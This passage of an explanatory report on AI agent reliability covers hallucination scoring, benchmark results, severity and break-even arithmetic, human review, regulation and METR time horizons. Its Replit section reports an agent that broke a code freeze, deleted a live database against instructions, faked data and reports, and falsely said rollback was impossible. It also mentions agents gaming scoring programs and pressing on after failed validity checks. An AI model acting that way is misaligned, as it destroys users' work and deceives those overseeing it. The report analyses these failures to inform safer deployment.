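p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive only when p is greater than t, so the model does best by answering when its confidence is above the threshold and abstaining when it is below. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% (the paper mistakenly gives 2) and 9 points at 90%. A model that is 80% sure should answer at the 75% threshold, where its expected score is 0.2 points, but not at the 90% threshold, where it would lose 1 point on average. A threshold of 0 is the same as ordinary grading.

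Some school exams have long penalised wrong answers, as have some hallucination tests. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state how confident the model should be before it answers, because the right level of caution is otherwise unclear. They also want this rule in the main benchmarks that developers compete on, such as SWE-bench, since a separate hallucination test would have little influence beside them. A tester could repeat the same questions at several confidence thresholds to see whether the model abstains when it should, which would test calibration without asking the model for a percentage.

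The argument about scoring correctly shows that guessing is the best strategy on these tests. It gives weaker support for the claim that the tests cause models to guess, because it does not measure how much of any model's guessing comes from them. If the tests were the main cause, leading models should all guess heavily, but not all of them do.

### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a benchmark of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, from a firm that compares AI models. Artificial Analysis asks each model 3,000 questions once, and the model may decline to answer. The firm then calculates what it calls the hallucination rate:

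hallucination rate = incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The denominator is the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, so the rate measures how often the model gave a wrong answer when it should have declined, rather than the share of its answers that are wrong.

In autumn 2026 the rate varied widely between models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Among Google's models, Artificial Analysis found a rate of 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, both at high effort.

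A model could reach a hallucination rate of 0% by refusing every question, so readers also need to know its accuracy. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in the autumn results that included the two Gemini models, with 68% of questions correct. Its net score, the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, was 46, so it must have answered about 22% incorrectly, which gives a hallucination rate of about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, so it must have answered about 59% correctly and 5% incorrectly. Leaving partial answers aside, about one in four of Claude Fable 5.1's answers was wrong, compared with about one in fourteen of Gemini 4 Carbon's.

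A researcher who checks every answer against a source may prefer Claude Fable 5.1 because it gets more answers right, but someone who can't check would do better with Gemini 4 Carbon.

Developers can evidently change this behaviour quickly. In November 2025, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 53% of questions correctly, the most of any of the 40 models tested, but had a hallucination rate of 88%. Google's best rate fell to 4% within a year. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's rate fell from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, without loss of accuracy. Artificial Analysis later replaced questions that had become too easy, so the older figures are not strictly comparable with those for GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4, but this change is unlikely to explain a fall as large as Google's.

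Some scoring has also moved toward what Kalai and colleagues recommended. AA-Omniscience's net score takes off one point for each wrong answer, the same penalty as their rule at a 50% threshold. In its overall Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis (2026) gives accuracy on the benchmark a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5%. These weights don't necessarily favour guessing, even though accuracy counts for more. Suppose a model answers 1,500 of the 3,000 questions correctly and declines the rest. If it guesses on one more question, with probability p of being correct, it gains 10p/3,000 index points for accuracy on average and loses 5(1 − p)/1,500 for hallucination. It breaks even at p = 0.5, so it should guess only if it is more than 50% sure. But HLE-Diamond, a test of reasoning and knowledge that is also part of the index, scores answers only as right or wrong, so guessing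 still helps there.

Users can sometimes detect a guess by asking the same question again. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for one person's birthday, which would give a user reason to doubt its answers. Kalai and colleagues note that researchers have used this kind of inconsistency to detect hallucinations, but the method misses a mistake that the model repeats every time.

### When an agent finds a problem and carries on

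An agent may find clear evidence of a problem and still not act on it. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 97 tasks from industrial quality control, where each stage of an analysis depends on earlier checks. For example, before analysing factory measurements, the agent has to check the gauge that produced them. If the gauge's error accounts for more than 30% of the variation in the measurements, or if the gauge can distinguish fewer than five categories, the analyses that rely on it are invalid, and the agent should stop or take another route.

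Peng and colleagues compared decisions at the same point in the same workflow, changing only the data, so that the agent should continue in one version and stop in the other. An agent that always stopped would do as badly as one that never stopped. On average, 13 models were right 92% of the time when they should have continued and 19% of the time when they should have stopped.

The agents often had the information they needed. In 272 of the cases where they should not have continued, they correctly reported the result of the relevant check, but they took the wrong route in 201 of those cases. In 174 cases, the agent completed the check before it ran the analysis that the result ruled out.

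This scoring is strict because it counts a forbidden calculation as an error even if the agent leaves it out of the final report. Peng and colleagues therefore had experts examine a sample of reports from 11 of the agents. The experts' judgements suggest that the reports relied on invalid evidence in 47% of the cases where the agent reached such a decision, with a range of 31 to 61%. This error rate is much better than the 19% suggests, but still too high for anyone who plans to use the reports unchecked.

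The instructions were partly responsible because they did not say that an agent could finish the task by stopping early. When Peng and colleagues added this permission, the highest-ranked agent's success rate rose from 23% to 79% on decisions where it should not continue, but fell from 82% to 67% on decisions where it should. Even with the permission, 12 of the 13 agents succeeded on less than half of the decisions where they should not continue.

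A company that wants to use an agent's warnings may therefore need to build the response into the scaffold, for example with a program that blocks the next stage whenever the gauge check fails. This works only for checks that someone thought of in advance, and only if the program controls access to what the agent needs next. In 40 of the tasks where the agent should have stopped or changed route, it already had the data and could run the forbidden analysis.

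### What people expect a model to get right

With language models, it is less safe than with people to assume that someone who can do a difficult task can also do an easier one of the same kind. People who delegate work usually make this assumption. They expect, for example, that an accountant who can prepare a company's tax return can add up a column of figures.

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., *Nature*, 2024) tested GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and tasks that involved transforming information. It estimated how difficult people would find each task, for example from the number of carries in an addition. Models made more errors on harder tasks, but even the larger and more extensively trained models had no error-free range of easy tasks, so users could not avoid errors by giving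 them only easy work. Those models were also less likely than earlier ones to avoid a question and more likely to give a plausible wrong answer, and people who checked the answers often missed the errors.

For *Do Large Language Models Perform as Expected?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected about 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of how people changed their expectations about a model's answer to one question after seeing it answer another. These changes followed predictable patterns, but the models' results often did not match people's expectations. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse than a smaller one on the questions people chose to give it, because people who had seen it succeed trusted it with questions it could not answer.

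Both studies used models that are now several generations old, and newer models no longer share a single pattern. Some have clearly reversed the shift from avoiding questions to answering them wrongly. Gemini 4 Argon rarely gives a wrong answer when it could decline, while GPT-6.2 Astra does so more than half the time.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that people can still be misled by what they see a model do. A human analyst who writes that a gauge has failed its check would not normally use its readings, so a manager who saw an agent perform the check correctly would have good reason to expect it not to use them either. Most failures in Li and colleagues' business tasks also looked like finished jobs, which gave the customer little reason to suspect a problem. But neither experiment asked people to predict what an agent would do, so these results can't show whether users have become better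 at such predictions since 2024.

Overall success rates are much easier to predict than individual results. Artificial Analysis compared the net scores of 86 models on its public questions with their scores on its private ones. The correlation was 0.991, and the average difference was 0.2 points on a scale from −100 to 100. So a company that tests a model on a large sample of its own questions can expect a similar success rate on further questions of the same kind, but it can't predict from that test which answers will be wrong.

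### Predicting success from the demands of a task

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tried to predict whether a model would succeed on individual questions. They created 18 scales for what a question demands, such as reasoning, attention and subject knowledge, and had a language model rate each question on every scale. For each of 15 models, they then used its record on questions from 63 tasks to train a program that estimates that model's chance of success from the ratings.

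Suppose a model fails many advanced law questions. A program that learns only from the wording of the questions may conclude that the model is bad at law, while one that has ratings of what each question requires can learn that the model fails when questions need specialised knowledge and several steps of reasoning, and apply this to medical questions.

The results were consistent with that idea. Predictions based on demands were better than those based on the questions' wording, especially on tasks and benchmarks absent from the program's training data. They were still less accurate there than on questions like those in the training set. A company considering a new use can therefore make better predictions from demands than from wording alone, but it still needs to test the model on its own tasks. If it changes models, it also needs results from the new one, because the old results may no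 longer apply.

An agent's inconsistency limits how well anyone can predict its failures. Agent A from the previous section has a 60% chance of success on every task, so even a perfect predictor could only give 60% each time, for an AUROC of 0.5 and a Brier score of 0.24. Agent B's results never vary, so a predictor could in principle be right every time. GPT-6 Astra resembles agent B and Kimi-K3 resembles agent A, so GPT-6 Astra should be easier to predict.

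Work with customers is also harder to rate in advance than exam questions, which include all the information at the start. Two employees may send an IT agent the same request for permission to edit files, when one has no access and the other already has read-only access. An agent at Li and colleagues' fictional bank failed in the second case. A predictor that sees only the opening message would give both requests the same chance of success.

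## Severity: how reliable a system must be for a given use

To decide whether to use an agent, a company needs to know how much harm its failures would do, as well as how often it fails and on which tasks. Someone may never notice that an agent has mislabeled 2% of their holiday photographs, but a company will soon stop using an agent that sends 2% of its payments to the wrong account.

### Probability times severity

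Engineers often measure risk as the probability of a harmful event multiplied by its severity. Rabanser and colleagues apply this formula, which they take from a 1981 paper by Kaplan and Garrick, to agents:

risk = probability of a violation × average severity of a violation

A violation is a breach of a rule the tester set in advance, such as a ban on deleting records. In the customer service tasks of τ-bench, the agent had to verify the customer's identity, charge and refund the correct amounts, make no unauthorised changes and resist attempts to get round the policy. A language model read the record of each run and rated the severity of any violation as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1). Only the most severe violation in each run counted. The safety score is 1 minus the risk.

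This method can find harm that success rates miss, because an agent may break a rule on the way to a correct result. But the score depends heavily on the severity scale. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of runs scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of runs. If "low" means a refund that is a dollar short and "high" means the loss of the customer database, few companies would agree that the second is only four times as bad as the first. They can instead estimate the financial cost of each violation, although estimates for events that have never happened will be rough.

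An average cost can be misleading even when the cost of each mistake is correct. Suppose agents G and H each handle 10,000 requests a year. Agent G makes a $2 mistake on one request in ten. Agent H makes no small mistakes, but on each request it has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying records worth $200,000. Both have an expected cost of 20 cents per request, or $2,000 a year.

Agent G's mistakes will cost close to $2,000 every year, which its owner can budget for. Agent H's will probably cost nothing for decades, but each year there is a 1% chance that they will cost $200,000, which could put a small firm out of business. An insurer that covers thousands of such firms could reasonably treat the two agents as equal, but the firm should prefer G. A trial of 1,000 requests would reveal agent G's mistakes but almost certainly none of agent H's.

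Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide the harm done by an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and catastrophically the other 1%. They report safety separately and treat it as a requirement an agent must meet, however well it scores on everything else.

### The break-even success rate

A simple calculation shows how reliable an agent has to be before unattended use pays. Let V be the value of a success, after the cost of running the agent, and L the loss from a failure. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the expected gain per task is

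pV − (1 − p)L

which is positive only when

p > L / (V + L)

Suppose a company gains $20 from each invoice an AI agent processes correctly, and each mistake costs it $2,000. The company comes out ahead on average only if the agent succeeds more than 2,000/2,020 of the time, or about 99%. An agent that succeeds 98% of the time would lose the company an average of $20.40 per invoice.

| Loss from a failure, if a success is worth $20 | Success rate needed |
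|---|---|
| $5 | 20% |
| $20 | 50% |
| $200 | 90.9% |
| $2,000 | 99.0% |
| $20,000 | 99.9% |
| $2,000,000 | 99.999% |

The best success rate in Li and colleagues' business tasks was 66.5%. At that rate, unattended use would be worthwhile only if a failure did less than about twice as much harm as a success did good.

In Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and three colleagues estimated that unattended agents in critical infrastructure, or where public safety is at stake, will need to succeed 99.9% to 99.999% of the time. They did not derive these figures, but under the break-even rule, such rates are needed when a failure does 1,000 to 100,000 times as much harm as a success does good. They wrote in March 2026 that no agent came close to these rates. They also doubted that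 steady progress would close the gap within a few years, because the last fractions of a percent are the hardest to gain.

The rule compares using the agent with leaving the work undone. If a clerk already processes the invoices at an average gain of $8 each, after wages and the clerk's own mistakes, the agent has to gain more than that, which raises the required success rate from 99.0% to 99.4%. The rule also doesn't capture the difference between agents G and H, because L is an average. An average of $2,000 could mean that every failure costs $2,000, or that 99 failures in 100 cost nothing and the other costs $200,000.

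### Adding a human reviewer

A company can have a person check each result before it takes effect. Suppose a check costs r and the reviewer catches a share c of the failures. When the reviewer catches one, the company gains nothing from the task but avoids the loss. The expected gain becomes

pV − (1 − p)(1 − c)L − r

Suppose an agent gets 95% of invoices right and each review costs $5. Without review, the company loses an average of $81 per invoice. With a reviewer who catches 90% of the mistakes, it gains $4 per invoice. If the reviewer catches only half, it loses $36. The reviewer has to catch at least 86% of the mistakes for the company to break even.

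Rabanser and colleagues distinguish augmentation, in which a person approves the agent's work, from automation, in which the agent's output is final. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful for augmentation but unacceptable for automation. They think this distinction explains why programmers adopted AI coding assistants so widely despite their mistakes.

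The Princeton University response claims that human oversight compensates for an agent's shortcomings, which assumes that reviewers catch most failures. But it gives no figure for how many they catch, and it describes collaboration between people and agents on multi-step tasks as "woefully under-theorized and under-measured".

There are reasons to think the share is often low. People tend to accept a machine's output without checking it properly, which psychologists call automation bias. In the 2024 study by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, people often missed language models' errors, though the tasks were not office work. A reviewer who read only the conversation would probably have missed most of the failures in Li and colleagues' business tasks, because they looked like finished jobs. Comparing the database with the customer's request could have revealed them, but that takes longer and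 raises r.

Programming suits review unusually well because programmers can run tests on the code before they accept it, so the evidence from coding assistants may not apply to a clerk who approves two hundred refunds a day. Better agents could also make reviewers less attentive, since someone who checks an agent with a 99.9% success rate will see about one mistake in a thousand results. At that success rate, review may not be worth paying for. In the invoice example, even a reviewer who catches 90% of the agent's mistakes would cost $5 per invoice and save $1.80 on average.

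A reviewer also can't prevent anything if the agent acts before asking, as happened to a Replit customer in July 2025.

### The Replit database deletion

Replit sells an agent that builds software from descriptions in ordinary language, a practice known as vibe coding. Jason Lemkin used it to build an app for SaaStr, the community he founded for people who run software businesses. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that on 17 July he called Replit "the most addictive app I've ever used". The next day he complained that the agent kept covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports. He then discovered that it had deleted the app's live database.

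Lemkin had told the agent not to change anything without his permission and had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may alter the software. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. By its account, the agent's database queries returned empty results, and the agent then ran commands that deleted the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. The commands reached live data because Replit used a single database for both testing and the live app, which Lemkin had not realised.

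When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had run commands without authorisation, "panicked" at the empty results and violated his instructions. Fortune (2025) quotes it as calling the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part" and claiming to have "destroyed months of work in seconds", although Lemkin had been using Replit for only about nine days. A language model produces such explanations the same way it produces any other text, so the word "panicked" is poor evidence of what caused the deletion.

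The agent also falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit's rollback feature could not restore a database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked, according to his posts reported in The Register, though Fortune describes the recovery as manual. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already said a rollback reverses database changes. SaaStr notes that the agent did not have access to Replit's internal documentation on backups.

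Lemkin later told Fortune that, with more experience, he would have challenged the agent's claim. He seems to have believed the claim at first, even though he had caught the agent inventing data that same day and had a strong interest in getting his records back. One case can't show how common this is, but it is consistent with automation bias.

Most of these details come from Lemkin's posts and screenshots, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the live database. He wrote that this was "unacceptable and should never be possible". Lemkin resumed using Replit on 19 July. On 20 July he tried to impose another code freeze, and the agent broke it within seconds.

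### Limiting the damage without improving the model

Within days, Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate test databases from live ones, improve its rollback system and add a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change anything. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Lemkin would also receive compensation.

Replit now gives each published app two databases. The agent can change the development database but not the live one, and it reads live data through a read-only copy. The structure of the live database changes only when the user publishes a new version of the app. Before making a change that could remove data, Replit flags it, offers a test on a copy and waits for the user's approval.

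Permissions and backups can reduce the harm from failures without a better model. Permissions remove some failures, because an agent without the right to delete live records can't delete them, however badly it misreads a situation. The eleven warnings only made the deletion less likely and did not prevent it. Backups reduce the loss when a failure does happen. If a working backup cuts the cost of a failure from $2,000 to $50, the break-even success rate in the invoice example falls from 99% to 71%. Few improvements to a model would have as large an effect. The Princeton response describes such undo mechanisms as especially important where nobody checks an agent's work before it takes effect.

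These safeguards have gaps. Replit warns that if a user renames a column and doesn't confirm the rename when publishing, the column's data will be lost, so a user who approves changes without reading them can still destroy live records. SaaStr objected that a planning mode lets people ask questions safely during a code freeze but does not enforce the freeze. Backups also can't undo a sent email or a leaked customer list.

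Permissions are hardest to set when an agent needs the same power to do its job that it could use to do harm. A refund agent has to be able to pay refunds, and Rabanser and colleagues found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violations. The airline could limit the loss from any single mistake by letting the agent approve refunds of up to $200 and sending larger ones to staff. It would also need a daily limit, because a thousand mistaken $200 refunds would still cost it $200,000.

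### Targets in aviation and industry

Industries with dangerous equipment set numerical limits on failure and make them stricter as the consequences get worse. Rabanser and colleagues cite a US Federal Aviation Administration target of no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Industrial safety standards divide protective equipment into Safety Integrity Levels. For the strictest level, SIL 4, Rabanser and colleagues put the maximum probability of dangerous failure at 1 in 100,000. However, the standard treats equipment that runs continuously differently from equipment that acts only on demand, such as an emergency valve.

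An agent that completes ten tasks an hour with a 99.9% success rate will fail about once every 100 hours. This rate isn't directly comparable to the aviation figure, which counts only catastrophes, because most of the agent's failures might be trivial. But AI developers could copy aviation's method of deciding how bad each kind of failure would be, limiting how often it may happen, and requiring evidence before the system enters service. Getting that evidence is hard because demonstrating a very low failure rate takes an enormous amount of testing.

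### What the rules for AI require

The EU's AI Act sets requirements of this kind for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, but without numbers. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. It is unclear whether this covers differences between identical runs or only decline over time. Developers must state the system's accuracy, and the measures they used, in its instructions. They must also make it "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, for example through backups and fail-safe plans. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy and robustness. The article does not require developers to publish a figure for consistency or for the severity of failures.

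In July 2026 the European Union postponed these requirements until 2 December 2027 for listed uses, which include employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* attributes the delay to the need to have technical standards in place first. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 15, but it allows exemptions from parts of the article for products that other EU laws regulate at least as strictly. Systems on the market before the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A general coding agent or an airline's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

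In the United States, the main federal guidance on testing is voluntary. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, NIST AI 800-2, open for comment until the end of March. The draft covers how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results, and focuses on models' capabilities.

*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), written by members of the Princeton University group, asks NIST to make reliability an objective in its own right. It argues that this would fulfill a commitment in NIST's own framework for managing AI risk. NIST's draft treats the number of runs per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and certainty, but the comment asks NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. It also asks that test reports include the worst outcomes and the spread of severity as well as the average, and state whether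 the results are meant to support use with or without a human reviewer. An evaluator who followed this advice would report agents G and H differently if the tests were large enough to catch agent H's rare failure.

International guidance has not filled the gap. In July 2026, NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, published advice on evaluation that does not cover tests of agents. For questions such as agent reliability, the advice refers readers to other documents, including NIST AI 800-2 and the paper by Rabanser and colleagues. In August, NIST released a further draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which describes how an organisation can assemble its own tests for an AI system based on what it wants to find out.

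## Task length: how success falls as the work gets longer

An agent's success rate on jobs that take an employee ten minutes is a poor guide to how it will do on jobs that take a whole day, because longer jobs give it more chances to make a mistake it can't undo. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has produced the best-known measurements of how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

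### METR's time horizon

A time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. Human time is used only to measure difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon does not mean the agent works for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

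METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours. For tasks without reliable timings, METR mostly relies on an expert's estimate.

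Next, METR runs the agent on each task, currently six times, and a program marks each run as a success or a failure. Staff review runs in which the agent may have cheated the scoring program and correct the scores if necessary.

METR then fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of task length, so going from 10 to 20 minutes counts as the same step as going from 5 to 10 hours. METR uses a formula equivalent to

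success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, and METR chooses h and β separately for each model to fit its results as closely as possible. When t equals h, the success rate is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope, β, determines how fast success falls around that point. The horizon at any other success rate p is

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Suppose h is two hours and β is 1. The agent should then succeed on 80% of 30-minute tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. If β is 0.5, the curve is flatter, and the 80% horizon falls to seven and a half minutes, although the 50% horizon is still two hours.

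The 50% horizon has grown quickly. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, cites METR's estimates of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 (the model behind the original ChatGPT), 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR (2026) found that the longest horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. For models released since 2023, it estimated a doubling time of 131 days.

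At an agent's 50% horizon, its success rate averages about 50% across tasks, but the rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### A constant risk of failure

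The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose that an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each minute of a task, counted in human working time, however much of the task it has already done. Its success rate at length t is then

success rate = 2^(−t/T50)

where T50 is the 50% horizon. This is the engineers' formula for a pump with a constant failure rate, written with a half-life. Each additional T50 of work halves the chance of success, so an agent with a two-hour horizon would complete 25% of four-hour tasks and about 6% of eight-hour tasks.

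The formula also gives the horizon at any other success rate. Setting 2^(−t/T50) equal to p and solving for t gives

t = T50 × log₂(1/p)

The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, because log₂(1/0.8) is 0.32. The 99% horizon is 0.0145 times the 50% horizon, or about one seventieth, and the 99.9% horizon is about one seven-hundredth. An agent that completes half of its two-hour tasks would reach 99% success only on tasks of less than two minutes.

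METR's results for two models show how well this works. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum posts, cites METR's figures for GPT-5, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports those for Claude Opus 4.5. The last three rows of the table follow from the formulas.

| | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon (METR) | 2 h 17 min | 4 h 49 min |
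| 80% horizon (METR) | 25 min | 27 min |
| 80% horizon with a constant failure rate | 44 min | 93 min |
| 99% horizon with a constant failure rate | 2 min | 4 min |
| 99% horizon on METR's curve | 30 seconds | 7 seconds |

GPT-5's 80% horizon is less than a fifth of its 50% horizon, and Claude Opus 4.5's is about an eleventh. Ord's model, which assumes a constant failure rate, predicts about a third for both. METR's curves are therefore flatter than Ord's model predicts, with more failures on short tasks and more successes on very long ones.

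The last row extends METR's curve well beyond the success rates METR normally reports. It would mean that Claude Opus 4.5 needs shorter tasks than GPT-5 to reach 99%, which is hard to believe of a newer model with a horizon twice as long. METR does not publish 99% horizons. It says an accurate figure would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort it. METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow at about the same pace as the others, but their current length can't be worked out from that.

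### Why the curves are flatter

A constant failure rate could still describe each kind of task well. Suppose that the agent's half-life is 30 minutes on half of the tasks in a test and 10 hours on the other half. The average success rate falls to 80% at about 20 minutes and to 50% at about 97 minutes, a ratio of roughly one to five. At longer lengths, almost all the successes come from the second kind of task, so the average falls slowly. GPT-5 always passed some two-hour tasks and always failed others, which suggests that METR's tasks are a mixture of this sort.

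Some of the flatness comes from failures on very easy tasks. METR's logistic curve predicts almost certain success on these, so even occasional failures flatten the whole curve. METR tested this by changing Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, which would make the model look worse on that measure although the changes only improved its results.

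Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans also flatten the curve. If METR lists a two-hour task as a 20-minute task, an agent's failure on it counts as a failure on a short task. METR estimates that correcting for such errors might raise 80% horizons by about 20% and lower the longest 50% horizons by about 30%, although it can't rule out much larger effects or none.

METR also compared several types of curve by fitting each to all but one family of similar tasks and predicting the results on the family left out. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best. With a shared slope, every model's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon, so the difference in that fraction between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 in the table may be largely noise. The Decoder may therefore have read too much into Claude Opus 4.5's figures when it took them to mean that the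 model "mainly shines on longer tasks". A Weibull curve, which includes Ord's model as a special case, predicted about as well as METR's usual curve.

The mismatch therefore rules out a single constant failure rate for all of METR's tasks, though each kind of task could still have its own constant rate. A company that needs 99% success can't get a safe task length by dividing a published 50% horizon by 70. In the table, the two formulas give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of four for GPT-5 and a factor of nearly forty for Claude Opus 4.5.

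### Few long tasks and rough human times

METR's January 2026 set has 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more and none takes longer than 30 hours. METR had actual human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. As models improve, their 50% horizons depend increasingly on these 31 tasks.

Claude Opus 4.6 passed some of the hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence of the task length at which its success would fall off. Lee reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours around the 12-hour estimate, and quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." When METR left out the tasks it had published, the estimate fell to about seven hours. Most of the change came from a handful of machine learning tasks on which Claude Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of the published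 tasks, and METR took the result as an example of how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

The human times are uncertain even where METR measured them. METR calculates that 80% of individual timings are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The longest listed times are particularly likely to be overestimates, because a long time can result from an unusually slow tester as well as from a long task.

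Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the testers are a small and biased sample and that the tasks are unrealistic. Programs score every task, which excludes most work that requires value judgements. The agent never has to coordinate with other agents and rarely has to economise on a limited resource, and its mistakes rarely have serious consequences. Witkin takes this list largely from METR's own paper but concludes more harshly that the results are almost no evidence of whether AI will replace many workers.

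METR's choice of curve also affects the estimates. Other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its calculations, and the correction reduced some recent 50% horizons by as much as 20%.

METR replies that most reasonable alternatives still give results within its published confidence intervals, which often run from half the estimate to double it. An error of that size makes it hard to rank two models released in the same month, but it matters much less for growth from 30 seconds to several hours, an increase of several hundred times. If slow testers made every human time twice as long as it should be, every horizon would also be twice as long, and the doubling time would stay the same. But if the error is greater for longer tasks, as METR suspects, growth will look faster than it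 is.

The growth rate also depends on which tasks METR includes. For models released since 2023, the older set of 170 tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days, compared with 131 days for the newer set. Both sets show rapid growth, but a forecast that extends them for three years would differ by a factor of about three. (Three years contain about 6.6 doublings at the slower rate and 8.4 at the faster one.)

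### The November 2026 update

On its results page, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the January tasks. In November 2026 it published an update with new tasks, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially. The summary gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original chart, close to the 131 days METR calculated in January.

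Models did worse where the work required judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that the weakness on open-ended tasks did not surprise him, and he welcomed tests of this kind.

The weakness probably comes partly from how developers train models. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, as with code and mathematics. It is harder to use for choosing a research direction, where success may take months to confirm and experts may disagree about whether the choice succeeded.

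To locate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the best models fail as well as tasks they pass. It can make tasks harder by making them longer, but then someone has to spend days or weeks completing each one to time it. It can also make them more open-ended, but then people have to score every run, and they may disagree. Automatic scoring takes less work but can be too generous. In earlier work, METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

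### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI has avoided some of these problems by studying the work its own staff give to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update to a September report with the same main title, estimates how often agents completed research tasks without help:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

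Success rates here also fall more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate would predict. Under Ord's model, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. If the tasks in the second row are about twice as long as those in the first, agents should have completed 5% of them in March and 21% in October. They did considerably better both times. As with METR's tasks, the averages probably combine tasks that agents handle well with tasks they often fail.

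OpenAI's breakdown by type of work supports this. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users). TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure between August and October. An OpenAI manager deciding what to delegate would learn more from these differences than from the estimated length of the job.

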